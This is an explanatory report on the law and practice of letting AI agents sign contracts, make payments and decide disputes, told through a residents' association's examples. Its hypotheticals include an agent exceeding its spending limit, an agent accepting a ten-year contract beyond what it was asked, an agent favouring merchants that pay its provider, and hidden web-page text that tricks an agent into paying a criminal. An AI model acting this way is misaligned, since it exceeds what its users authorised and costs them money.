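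The choice of roofing bid is the weakest candidate for automation. Suppose one roofer asks $160,000 with a ten-year warranty and another asks $180,000 with 25 years. Software can verify both licences and check the arithmetic, but no existing policy sets a price on the extra 15 years of warranty. The owners could set one and let software apply it, but they would then have made most of the decision themselves. Since the association replaces its roof perhaps once in 30 years, it also has too few past choices to test the software on. The board should make this choice itself, after at least one member has read the bids the manager left out.

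## Signing contracts

Once the board has chosen a roofer, the president signs the contract, but the law rarely requires a person to sign it. If an AI agent accepted the roofer's terms on the association's behalf, the contract would usually be just as binding, even if no person on either side had read it.

### Contracts that nobody has read

The main US rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under its section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms, in the wording of the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*. The section also covers contracts between a person and a program, such as when someone orders a book from a website.

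Under Section 14, a party can't get out of a contract merely because no person reviewed it. Ordinary law still governs the contract's terms, so the party can argue that the other side lied or that a term is illegal.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court similarly may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, 2004, 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h)). TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that the Act does not specify what makes a machine's action attributable to anyone.

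Under UETA, a uniform state law, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters regarded a program as a tool of whoever uses it. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to them. Kern's *From Code to Consent* reports a similar prevailing opinion in Germany, that someone who uses an AI system shows a general intention to be bound by what it does. A contract is therefore easy to attribute to the association when it runs its own agent, but difficult when a hacker takes over the agent or the property manager uses it for a private purchase.

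### The UN's model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Three of its articles matter most here.

Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed its formation or intervened in it. The court can still refuse on other grounds. According to the guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law, these include a term in the parties' own contract that requires a person to take a particular step.

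Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, what the contract was for, and how the parties or their trade normally operate. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent attribution.

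Article 8 offers a limited way out. The other party may not rely on an automated action if two things are true:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The parties can agree to a different rule. Article 8 is also optional for countries that adopt the Model Law, because some drafters thought that existing contract law could already deal with surprises and that a special rule might interfere with it.

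No country appears to have enacted any of this model law yet. The status table that UNCITRAL updated on 1 September has columns for earlier model laws but none for this one (UNCITRAL, 2026), and Kern had no national version to examine. A Commonwealth model law aims to make adoption easier, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. In May 2026, UNCITRAL's secretariat included Articles 7 and 8 in a draft that would combine its texts on electronic commerce (UNCITRAL, 2026). The United Arab Emirates has its own statute, which Kern says makes business owners liable for what their trading technology does.

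### A ten-year maintenance contract

Suppose the association asks its agent to arrange a year of maintenance for the new roof and lets it accept any offer costing up to $2,500. The agent finds a contractor who charges $2,400 a year, and it accepts the standard terms on the contractor's website. The terms set a minimum period of ten years and renew for another ten unless the customer cancels at least 90 days before the period ends. The association expected to spend $2,400 and now owes $24,000 over ten years.

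The association and the contractor have not agreed on a procedure for attributing the agent's actions, so Article 7 attributes the acceptance to whoever used the agent to arrange the maintenance. The association deployed the agent, set its limits and stood to benefit, so the acceptance counts as the association's, even though no board member knew about the ten years. The company that built the agent does not become a party to the contract by supplying the software, but the Model Law does not stop the association from bringing a claim against it.

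If the country has enacted Article 8, the association can try to show that it could not reasonably have expected the result. The test is objective, so the board's actual expectations are not decisive. Ten years is long for a maintenance contract but not bizarre, and the website stated the term openly. An association that tells software to accept standard terms can expect it to accept whatever those terms contain. The guide also treats information about how the system works as relevant, so a warning in the manual that the agent sometimes misses clauses might count against the association. However, the guide adds that such information may not settle the matter, because users may not understand it well enough.

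The association would have even more trouble showing that the contractor knew it wanted only one year. The contractor offers everyone the same ten years, and nothing suggested that the association wanted something different. The association would probably lose.

The association would have a stronger case if the agent had written "we need cover for one year" before it accepted. The contractor would then have had reason to suspect a mistake, and the association could argue that nobody expects an agent to contradict its own request a minute later. If the association won, the whole contract would not necessarily be cancelled. According to the guide, Article 8 can also stop a party from relying on particular terms, so a court might keep the maintenance agreement but remove the ten-year minimum.

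Without Article 8, the association must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. US courts can sometimes undo a contract if the other side had reason to know of a serious mistake, but they usually won't do so for a party that accepted the risk of being wrong. A board that lets software agree to terms nobody will read has arguably accepted that risk.

Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points to another possible way out of a contract. UETA lets an individual avoid a transaction in some circumstances if an automated system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error. The Forum applies this to shopping agents and thinks it partly explains why so many of them still ask for confirmation, since companies can't remove the protection by contract. However, the provision was written for a person who makes an error when using someone else's program, such as typing 100 instead of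 10 on a shop's website. It probably doesn't cover an error by the buyer's own agent, and the association is not an individual anyway.

An organisation should be careful about automating contract signing because the law readily enforces automated contracts. It cannot get out of a contract its agent signed merely because the terms surprised it, so it has to decide beforehand which terms the agent may accept.

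### Trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on contracts that software makes on bad terms is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set prices without human intervention. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut its platform off from outside price data, leaving few orders on the exchange. B2C2's program then used a default price its programmer had chosen for such situations, and offered to sell the currency ether for about 10 bitcoin each when the market price was about 0.04. Quoine's software forced other customers, who had traded with borrowed money, to buy at B2C2's price.

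Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued, among other things, that the trades were void because the buyers would never knowingly have paid 250 times the market price. Quoine's contract with B2C2 made completed trades irreversible, and the court held by four to one that Quoine had broken it.

To decide whether B2C2 had taken advantage of a mistake, the court had to establish what B2C2 knew. A program has no knowledge, and no employee was watching when the trades took place, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades happened. He had chosen the default price to protect B2C2 if market data ran out. He had not foreseen that other traders would buy at that price by mistake, and he had not set out to exploit such a mistake.

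This reasoning depended on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. The programmer had in effect made the decision in advance, so what he knew when writing the rule could count as what B2C2 knew when trading. When a language model accepts a contract, no one has made the decision in advance in this way. Nobody at the company that trained it knew about the association's roof, and the board member who typed "arrange maintenance" did not write a rule about ten-year terms. Finding out what that board member knew would tell a court little about why the agent accepted.

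UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on this point, such as one that would infer a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it. The drafters included no such rule and trusted judges to find the relevant facts in each case, so the gap left by *Quoine* remains.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have reversed the trades because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have recognised a fundamental error. His approach is better suited to AI agents because a court can judge what a sensible person would have made of the bargain without reconstructing anyone's thoughts from computer code. Article 8 similarly depends on what the other party ought to have known. Neither would help the association much, since a long maintenance contract is a far less obvious mistake than a price 250 times too high.

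### Authority the other side can see

When a person signs for an organisation, the legal question is whether they had authority. Actual authority is what the organisation has given them, as when the board tells the treasurer they may sign contracts worth up to $2,000. Apparent authority exists when the organisation's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone may act for it. If the organisation has let the treasurer sign $10,000 contracts for years, a contractor who doesn't know about the $2,000 limit may be able to enforce another contract of that size.

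US agency law generally treats a program as an instrument rather than a legal agent, because only a person can owe duties to a principal. The Model Law also avoids describing software as having a will of its own, and leaves agency law to govern the people who use the software. So a property manager who runs the association's software may need authority from the board, even though the software does not.

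A contractor who deals with software that is logged in to an association's account and can use its electronic signature has good reason to think the association stands behind what the software does. A private instruction to the software, such as "never agree to more than one year", may not change that. The association is in a much stronger position if it tells the contractor about the limit before any agreement. The Future of Privacy Forum describes technical protocols that let an agent show a seller what it has permission to do.

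A visible limit would also help under Article 8, because a contractor who has seen "one year maximum" can hardly claim to think that the association expected ten years. The association could also agree with its regular suppliers that no contract, renewal or amendment binds it until a named officer signs. Articles 5 and 7 both allow such a term. This is the most reliable way to reserve signing for an officer, because it binds the supplier as well as the association's own staff.

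### Who should bear the loss

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot gave a customer wrong information. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and the chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. Another page on the airline's website said he could not, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The case is often cited as proof that companies are bound by what their chatbots say, but the tribunal did not decide whether a chatbot can commit a company to a contract.

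The tribunal based the award on negligent misrepresentation, a rule of tort law (the law that compensates people for wrongful harm), because Moffatt had relied on careless information and lost money. It did not decide whether a chatbot can make a contract, and its rulings don't bind other courts.

Still, the case raises the question of whether tort law would handle agents' mistakes better than rules that attribute every action to the user. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because programs have no intentions for a court to examine, the law should judge the people who design, deploy and use them by objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. They also argue that replacing a human agent with software should not lower anyone's duty of care.

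The strict view, which binds the association even when its software agent misreads something, makes sense between the association and the contractor. The association chose the agent, instructed it and could have limited what it signed, while the contractor saw only an acceptance. If the association could cancel over such mistakes, contractors would have to check every automated order by telephone, and these orders would lose the speed that makes them useful.

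Supporters of a tort approach can reply that the user may be the wrong person to bear the loss. The board cannot inspect or retrain the model. If thousands of customers make the same bad bargain because of one defect, the developer is best placed to fix it and spread the cost. A court applying tort law can consider who could have prevented the harm and divide the loss between several careless parties, whereas a contract usually either binds the association or doesn't.

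But tort law has weaknesses too. A bad contract causes financial loss without injury or property damage, and courts are often reluctant to compensate that kind of loss. Agent providers also use their terms to shift responsibility to users, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that goes too far.

The two approaches can work together because they apply to different relationships. Attribution lets the contractor enforce the maintenance contract, and tort law may let the association recover some of the cost from the agent's developer. Until courts decide more of these claims, the association should assume it will pay.

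### Acts that need a person

UETA and the E-SIGN Act both exclude wills. Unlike a contract, which is an exchange between parties, a will expresses one person's wishes and takes effect when that person can no longer explain them. The formalities, typically a signature and two witnesses, provide evidence that the testator knew what they were signing and that nobody forced them to sign. Software can draft an excellent will, but the person has to make the choices in it themselves, as they do when voting.

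A notarised deed also needs a human signer and a human notary. The notary has to establish who is signing and, in many countries, that they understand the document and are signing willingly. Many US states allow this by video, but both people must still take part. Notarisation also slows people down before a serious step such as giving away a house, and an agent that completed it in a second would defeat that purpose.

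Kern notes that countries including Argentina, Chile and Vietnam require international sales contracts to be in writing, but seems to go too far in concluding that an AI system cannot make a binding declaration there. Writing mainly preserves evidence, and UNCITRAL's texts treat an electronic message as writing if people can consult it later. A signature is harder to automate, because under the same texts it must identify a person and indicate that person's intention about the document. Software can attach the president's signature to terms the president has never seen, but it is then less clear what intention the signature indicates.

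### Which contracts software can sign

UNCITRAL's guide reports that businesses have mostly used automated contracting for routine, low-risk transactions and for those under a framework agreed in advance. Reordering stock is the clearest case. Suppose the association buys cleaning supplies under an annual agreement that fixes the products and prices, caps each order at $400 and allows returns for 30 days. People have already settled every term that could cause lasting trouble, and the agent decides only when to order and how much. If it mistakenly orders the $400 maximum every week for a month, the association spends $1,600 and can return whatever it hasn't used.

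The agreement can also specify what happens after a mistake. Some trading platforms have rules for reversing erroneous transactions, whereas Quoine's terms made trades final. Since no country seems to have enacted the Model Law, Kern suggests that companies incorporate it by reference into their framework agreements or copy the relevant articles. Kern acknowledges that a small business may lack the bargaining power or legal advice to get good terms on attribution. In that case, the business should keep its agent's orders small.

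A price limit alone is a poor safeguard. The maintenance contract passed a $2,500 limit because the agent compared the limit with one year's fee. The association should instead cap the total commitment, which is the annual price multiplied by the minimum number of years, and forbid automatic renewal beyond the cap. Some terms need a separate rule because they have no price. An agent that clicks "I agree" on a free contract may give up the right to go to court, promise to use only one supplier, or consent to the sharing of residents' personal data.

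Such terms are a reason to involve a person only if that person reads them. Many people sign contracts without reading them, and the law generally holds them to the terms anyway. An agent can read every contract in full, and will probably notice an unusual renewal clause more often than a tired volunteer. The association should therefore have software read the roofing contract first and list the terms that differ from what the board approved. Before signing, the president should check those terms in the contract itself, along with the price, the warranty and the grounds for ending the contract, in case the software missed something.

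## Making payments

Payment mistakes are often harder to undo than contract mistakes, because an association that disputes a contract may still have its money, while one that has paid the wrong company must try to get it back. Banks therefore look for evidence that the customer wants each payment. Most of the rules on what counts as evidence were written before software could choose what to buy.

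### Consent to one amount and one payee

When someone buys a ladder online, the shop sends the card details and the total to its payment processor. The processor passes them through a card network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the account and the risk of fraud, then accepts or declines the payment. If it has doubts, it can ask the cardholder to confirm the purchase in the bank's app. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* notes that such systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website.

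The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires "strong customer authentication" for most online payments. Payers must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. The bank must also tie this proof to a specific amount and payee. If a payer approves €180 for a hardware shop, the resulting code won't work for €1,800 or for another shop.

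An owner who tells an agent to buy any suitable ladder for less than €200 hasn't approved an exact amount or a payee. The exceptions to the bank's check don't help much. Banks may skip it for some payments of up to €30, for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for payees the customer has listed as trusted. The check also doesn't apply when a payee collects money with permission the customer gave earlier, as a hotel does when it charges for the minibar.

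If that earlier authority didn't fix the amount and the charge was more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer can ask for a refund within eight weeks. This might help if an agent overpaid for a ladder, but not if it bought the wrong one at a normal price.

Some people will give an agent their password and let it read the codes on their phone. The directive normally limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised payment to €50, but not if the customer was grossly negligent. A bank could argue that sharing a password with software was grossly negligent. The customer could reply that a payment is authorised only if they consented to it, and that a record showing the correct password was used doesn't by itself prove consent.

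### When the agent has the login

US law is clearer about shared access, but worse for the customer. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, defines a transfer as unauthorised if "a person other than the consumer" started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The statute, available from GovInfo, generally limits the consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50, though late reporting can increase it.

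The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave access to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised. For example, if you lend your brother your debit card to buy $50 of groceries and he spends $500, you are liable for the full $500.

The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. On one reading, the agent is a tool, so the consumer started the transfer. On another, the company running the agent started it, using access the consumer had provided. The consumer bears the loss under either reading. If an agent with a $100 limit spends $400, its user probably can't recover the money from the bank.

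The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster made it with account details stolen from a company the consumer had shared them with. The same reasoning should protect someone whose login a hacker steals from an agent's provider. It is less clear whether a payment counts as unauthorised if hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into paying a criminal. The bank could argue that the consumer had given the agent access and that the agent started the transfer itself, while the consumer could argue that the criminal obtained the use of that access by fraud.

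Banks are responding with new terms. Some are banning personal agents such as Meta's Muse (Barmann, *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, 2026). Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

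The CFPB says that no contract can take away consumers' rights under the statute, and that carelessness can't increase their liability for an unauthorised transfer. A bank therefore can't use its terms to make a customer pay for a hacker's transfer. But if an agent exceeds its instructions, the new terms largely repeat what Regulation E already provides. Regulators would probably have to change the regulation to protect customers in that situation.

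### The Agent Payments Protocol

A bank that receives a payment request from an agent can't see what the customer asked the agent to do. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a technical standard that would supply signed evidence. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

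- The **shopping agent** finds the product, assembles the order and makes the purchase.
- The **merchant** sets out the items and the price, and checks that the agent may buy them.
- The **credential provider** supplies the means of payment and checks that the agent may use it.
- The **merchant payment processor** handles the payment and checks that it belongs to this order.
- The **trusted surface** is the screen where the user sees what they are agreeing to and consents.

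The user consents through two signed mandates. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate, which specifies what the agent may buy. The credential provider, the card network and the processor receive a Payment Mandate, which specifies how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means. Because the mandates are separate, the companies handling the payment don't need to see what the agent is buying. Each mandate contains a code calculated from the merchant's signed order, so nobody can attach the user's approval to a different order without detection.

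Both mandates can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers one finished order at an exact price, while an open mandate sets limits for an order the agent will complete later. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, those limits can include a range of amounts, a list of payees, a range of dates and a total budget for repeated purchases.

### Buying a ladder and a pair of shoes

In AP2's human-present mode, the user approves the finished order. Suppose the association's secretary asks an agent to find a ladder. It chooses one for $140, with $12 for delivery. Following the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

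1. The merchant signs an order for $152.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface, which shows the secretary the ladder, the shop, the card and the total.
3. The secretary approves with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token, a substitute for the card details that works only for this purchase.
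5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the order, and its processor checks that the token belongs to that order.
6. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the agent adds a $30 tool bag after the secretary has approved the order, the codes no longer match and the merchant must reject the purchase.

In the human-not-present mode, the user approves limits and leaves. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy some shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent repeats back its interpretation of the request. The user then signs open mandates, valid for 14 days, to buy those shoes in size 9 from one shop for at most $100 in total.

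Six days later, the price falls from $120 to $94. Delivery costs $5, so the agent signs closed mandates for $99 with its own key and sends them with the user's open ones. The credential provider checks that $99 is within the limit and that the shop is on the list, and the merchant checks that the shoes match the user's open mandate. The purchase goes through while the user is asleep. If delivery had cost $8, the total of $102 would have failed the check. The merchant or the credential provider could then have asked the user to approve the exact order, making it a human-present purchase.

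A limit on each order isn't enough if the agent can use the mandate again. Three $99 orders would each pass a $100 limit but cost $297 together. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the first attempt is rejected. It allows repeated purchases under a separate budget, which works only if the company checking the budget keeps a running total. All the companies must also read the numbers the same way. The specification defines the maximum for one order as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples gives it as 100.50. Software that mistook cents for dollars would read a $200 limit as $20,000.

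AP2 requires the trusted surface to run on ordinary, predictable code without a language model. A model might misdescribe the order or follow an instruction hidden in the shop's web page, and the user would then approve something other than what the screen showed. The rule makes the screen show the mandate accurately, but the shopping agent still drafts it. If the user wanted trail shoes and the agent wrote "road shoes", the screen will show road shoes and the user has to notice the mistake.

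AP2 also lets one company perform all five roles. In one version, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then shows only that the company claimed the user consented, which is weaker evidence if the user and the company later disagree.

### What OpenAI and the card networks offer

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, resembles the ladder purchase because the user passes a security check every time. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The wallet also records what the user allowed the agent to buy. It is available first to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers.

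OpenAI expects fuller delegation later, which would be closer to the shoe purchase. Steele says it would come with biometric checks and clear records of what users authorised.

Visa's partnership with OpenAI would let users cap spending, limit which merchants can be paid and decide which purchases need approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*. Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks, in which the bank reverses a card payment after a complaint. The companies say the system could later pay business invoices and let coding agents buy computing power.

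Mastercard has announced that agents will be able to buy services for businesses. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy advertising. Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what a user approved. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that banks, networks and merchants could check such a record without relying on one another's private logs.

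These controls work best for things a payment company can see, such as the amount and the merchant. If the coffee shop's agent stays within a $500 limit but buys advertisements in the wrong city, the payment will look normal to the company.

### Authorised, delivered and wrong

Wagman predicts that approval of each purchase will disappear, which is plausible given OpenAI's plans and people's long experience with direct debits. Whether it should disappear depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

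Suppose approving a purchase takes 30 seconds, and the user values their time at $30 an hour. Each approval then costs 25 cents. If one purchase in a hundred is wrong and the user catches half of the mistakes, an approval saves on average

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

of the money the user would lose. It is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $0.25 / 0.005 = $50. On these assumptions, nobody should have to approve a $12 refill of printer paper, but a $900 nonrefundable flight deserves a look. Wagman's own example of a good mandate includes the condition "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which would keep individual approval for purchases like the flight.

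Approving the instruction rather than the payment also exposes a gap in the rules on who bears a loss. In Wagman's example, the agent that books the family holiday for the wrong weekend also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every merchant delivers exactly what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the family, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company, and Wagman says no rule determines which.

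The family bears the loss at first because they have already paid. The usual rules on attributing contracts and Regulation E both make it hard to shift the loss to anyone else. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that the type of card can also matter. US credit card law lets customers dispute goods that a merchant did not deliver as agreed, whereas Regulation E mainly covers errors in the transfer itself. Neither clearly covers cases where an agent orders the wrong item and the merchant delivers it as ordered.

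Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears each kind of loss, for example by assigning it to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chip cards, making companies that had not adopted the chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave those companies a strong reason to upgrade. For a US consumer paying by debit card, Wagman's test might work as follows.

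| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss now | Who could prevent it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the login from the agent's provider | The bank, apart from up to $50 if the customer reports it promptly | The provider |
| The agent has a $100 limit but spends $400 | The user | The provider |
| The agent books the wrong weekend despite a clear date | The user | The provider |
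| The user asks for "a weekend in June" and dislikes the agent's choice | The user | The user |
| The airline's agent hides the loss of the bags | The user, unless they can prove deception | The airline |

A New York enforcement attorney took a similar view at the conference PYMNTS covered, saying that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. But users who regret a purchase could claim the agent misunderstood them, and providers might respond by charging more or constantly asking for confirmation. A fair rule could make the provider liable only if the agent broke an instruction, such as a date, that it had recorded and the user had confirmed. Users who changed their minds would then have no claim.

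It would not cover an agent that follows its instructions while favouring merchants that pay its provider. OpenAI takes no share of purchases for now, but Wagman wants agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty before such arrangements become common. Companies are unlikely to agree among themselves who is liable, because each would prefer the others to pay.

### Arup and the fake video call

Organisations have less legal protection than consumers. Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so the residents' association cannot rely on it. Organisations therefore depend more on their own controls to stop a bad payment before it is sent.

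Dual release is a common control that applies maker-checker to transfers, with a separate login for each person. Another is the call-back check. When a supplier's bank details are new or have changed, an employee phones the supplier on a number the organisation already has, not one from the message containing the details. This check is meant to stop criminals who pose as suppliers or managers. Reported losses from this type of fraud came to about $2.8 billion in 2024, according to the FBI.

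The engineering company Arup lost HK$200 million, about US$25 million, in one such fraud early that year. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam at first, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were all deepfakes, imitations made with AI. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

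Arup had a person making the payments, and the criminals deceived that person. The employee was rightly suspicious at first but was reassured by seeing familiar faces. A call to head office before the first transfer would probably have stopped the fraud, since a later enquiry revealed it. Software could have helped by blocking large payments to new accounts until someone recorded such a call.

Replacing the employee with an AI agent would not remove the problem, because an agent might still act on a forged email even if a familiar face didn't influence it. Whether an employee or an agent handles the payment, the organisation needs to confirm the request through a channel the sender doesn't control. Dual release doesn't provide this confirmation if the second person sees only the same forged request.

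### The roofer's deposit

Suppose the roofing contract requires a $60,000 deposit. Three days before it is due, an email from the roofer's usual address says the company has changed banks. The association's software compares the new invoice with the contract. The name, amount and date match, but the account number is different, so the software blocks the payment.

The treasurer phones the roofer at the number in the signed contract. If the roofer knows nothing about a new account, somebody has probably broken into the company's email. If the change is genuine, the roofer reads out the new account number and the treasurer records it. A second board member checks that record and releases the transfer.

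The call takes a few minutes and guards against paying the wrong account, which the other checks can miss. US banks can generally rely on the account number in a transfer even if the account is in a different name. Banks in the eurozone and most UK banks now compare the name with the account before a transfer, which helps, but a criminal may have opened an account in a similar name. An AP2 mandate wouldn't replace the call either. It identifies a payee by an identifier, a name and sometimes a website, so someone still has to establish which bank account belongs to the roofer.

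Once a person has confirmed the account, software can prepare the later instalments and send each one when the treasurer confirms that the roofer has finished that stage. It can pay the association's $300 electricity bill without asking anyone if the account is unchanged and the amount is close to usual. The association can safely let software block any payment, because a false alarm causes only a delay. It should let software release a payment on its own only if a person has already confirmed the account and the association could afford to lose the money.

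## Hearings, arbitration and other dispute processes

A ruling that upholds a disputed fine goes against an owner who objects to it, so the law requires a proper procedure as well as a correct result. A correct ruling can still be invalid if the owner was never told of the accusation or if the wrong person made the decision.

### What software can supply

Due process consists of notice, a hearing, an impartial decision-maker and reasons. Software handles notice well. It can write to an owner in the owner's language the day after a missed payment and attach the rule and the bank record. But a message only counts as notice if it reaches someone, and MiDAS sent its questionnaires to accounts people had stopped checking. A better system would follow up by letter or telephone when it got no reply.

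A language model can also take down an owner's account at any hour and ask about gaps in it. This amounts to a hearing only if the account can change the result. An organisation can test that by running the same case twice with different explanations, a test that a human panel would fail if it had already made up its mind.

Software can be an impartial decider only if someone independent sets it up, as with the board's checking software. If the property manager who issued the fine also configures the program that reviews it, the owner is in effect appealing to the manager.

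One purpose of writing reasons is to make the decider think, although it seems like the easiest part for a language model to do. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court quoted an appeal court's remark that judges often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. If a panel decides in two minutes and asks a chatbot to write the explanation, the owner gets reasons for a decision that nobody has tested.

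### Mathews v. Eldridge and a $75 fine

US courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits based on a questionnaire and medical reports, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors: his interest in the benefits, how much an earlier hearing would reduce the risk of error, and the government's interest, including what such hearings would cost.

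The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability decisions depended largely on doctors' reports, that he could respond in writing, and that he could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on.

The test binds public bodies, and a residents' association is usually private, but it is still a useful way to think about the fine. Roughly, a safeguard is worth having if

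reduction in the chance of error × what the person could lose > cost of the safeguard.

Suppose software issues $75 late fines and gets 2% of them wrong, and a hearing before three owners would halve that error rate. Holding a hearing before every fine would save an average of 75 cents per case (0.01 × $75). Each hearing would take an hour of the owners' combined time, worth perhaps $30.

Hearings come closer to covering their cost if they are held only for owners who object. If 40% of contested fines are wrong and the panel corrects three-quarters of those, each hearing saves an average of 0.3 × $75 = $22.50. That is still less than the $30 a hearing costs, but if collection costs could push the bill to $1,000, the average saving would be $300.

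The kind of dispute matters too. Medical reports could settle most of Eldridge's case. Similarly, bank records can show whether a payment arrived on time, but not whether an owner who was in hospital deserves leniency.

Some legislatures already reserve certain dispute decisions for people. Before fining someone, a Florida homeowners' association must give 14 days' notice and offer a hearing before a committee of at least three people who are not its officers, directors or employees. The association cannot impose the fine unless the committee approves it. The rule was probably not written with AI in mind.

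### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

People who have a contract can agree to use arbitration instead. They choose a private arbitrator, whose ruling, called an award, courts will enforce and can overturn only on narrow grounds. The American Arbitration Association, known with its international division as the AAA-ICDR, is a large non-profit that administers such cases. In November 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator", which Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes as the first tool from a major arbitration body to generate awards.

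The tool handles construction disputes that have two parties and need no witnesses. If the roofer claimed $6,000 for extra timber and the association refused to pay, the case would go as follows, according to AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator*:

1. Both sides agree to use the tool. If either refuses, the case goes through ordinary arbitration.
2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and each side confirms or corrects the summary.
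3. The system produces an account of the case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both sides comment on it.
4. It analyses each issue for a human arbitrator, who can edit the analysis and give the system feedback.
5. It drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and signs.

AAA-ICDR (2025) calls the parties the first level of human oversight. They are well placed to notice if the system has misunderstood them, which even a human arbitrator may not discover until it is too late. However, they don't see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so the roofer can correct the system's account of the timber argument but not its assessment of the argument's strength. The roofer also cannot find out how much of the draft the arbitrator changed.

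The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. A 2025 Law360 article by two arbitration lawyers gives the number as about 1,400 cases, all decided on documents alone. Arbitrators don't always decide cases as they should, so the system may also have learned their habits from past awards.

The AAA advertises cost savings of 35–45% and rulings that arrive 20–25% sooner. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA has also projected a typical case length of 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. The two claims about time don't match, because going from 67.5 days to 37.5, the midpoints of those ranges, would be a cut of 44%.

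Both claims were also made before the tool had decided any cases. It had still not issued its first award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), although businesses filed almost 12,000 cases against each other with the AAA in 2025 (AAA-ICDR's *2025 AAA Annual Report*). Akin Gump attributes the savings to trials, and the lawyers in Law360 call them expected. Nobody can yet judge from real awards how well the tool decides cases.

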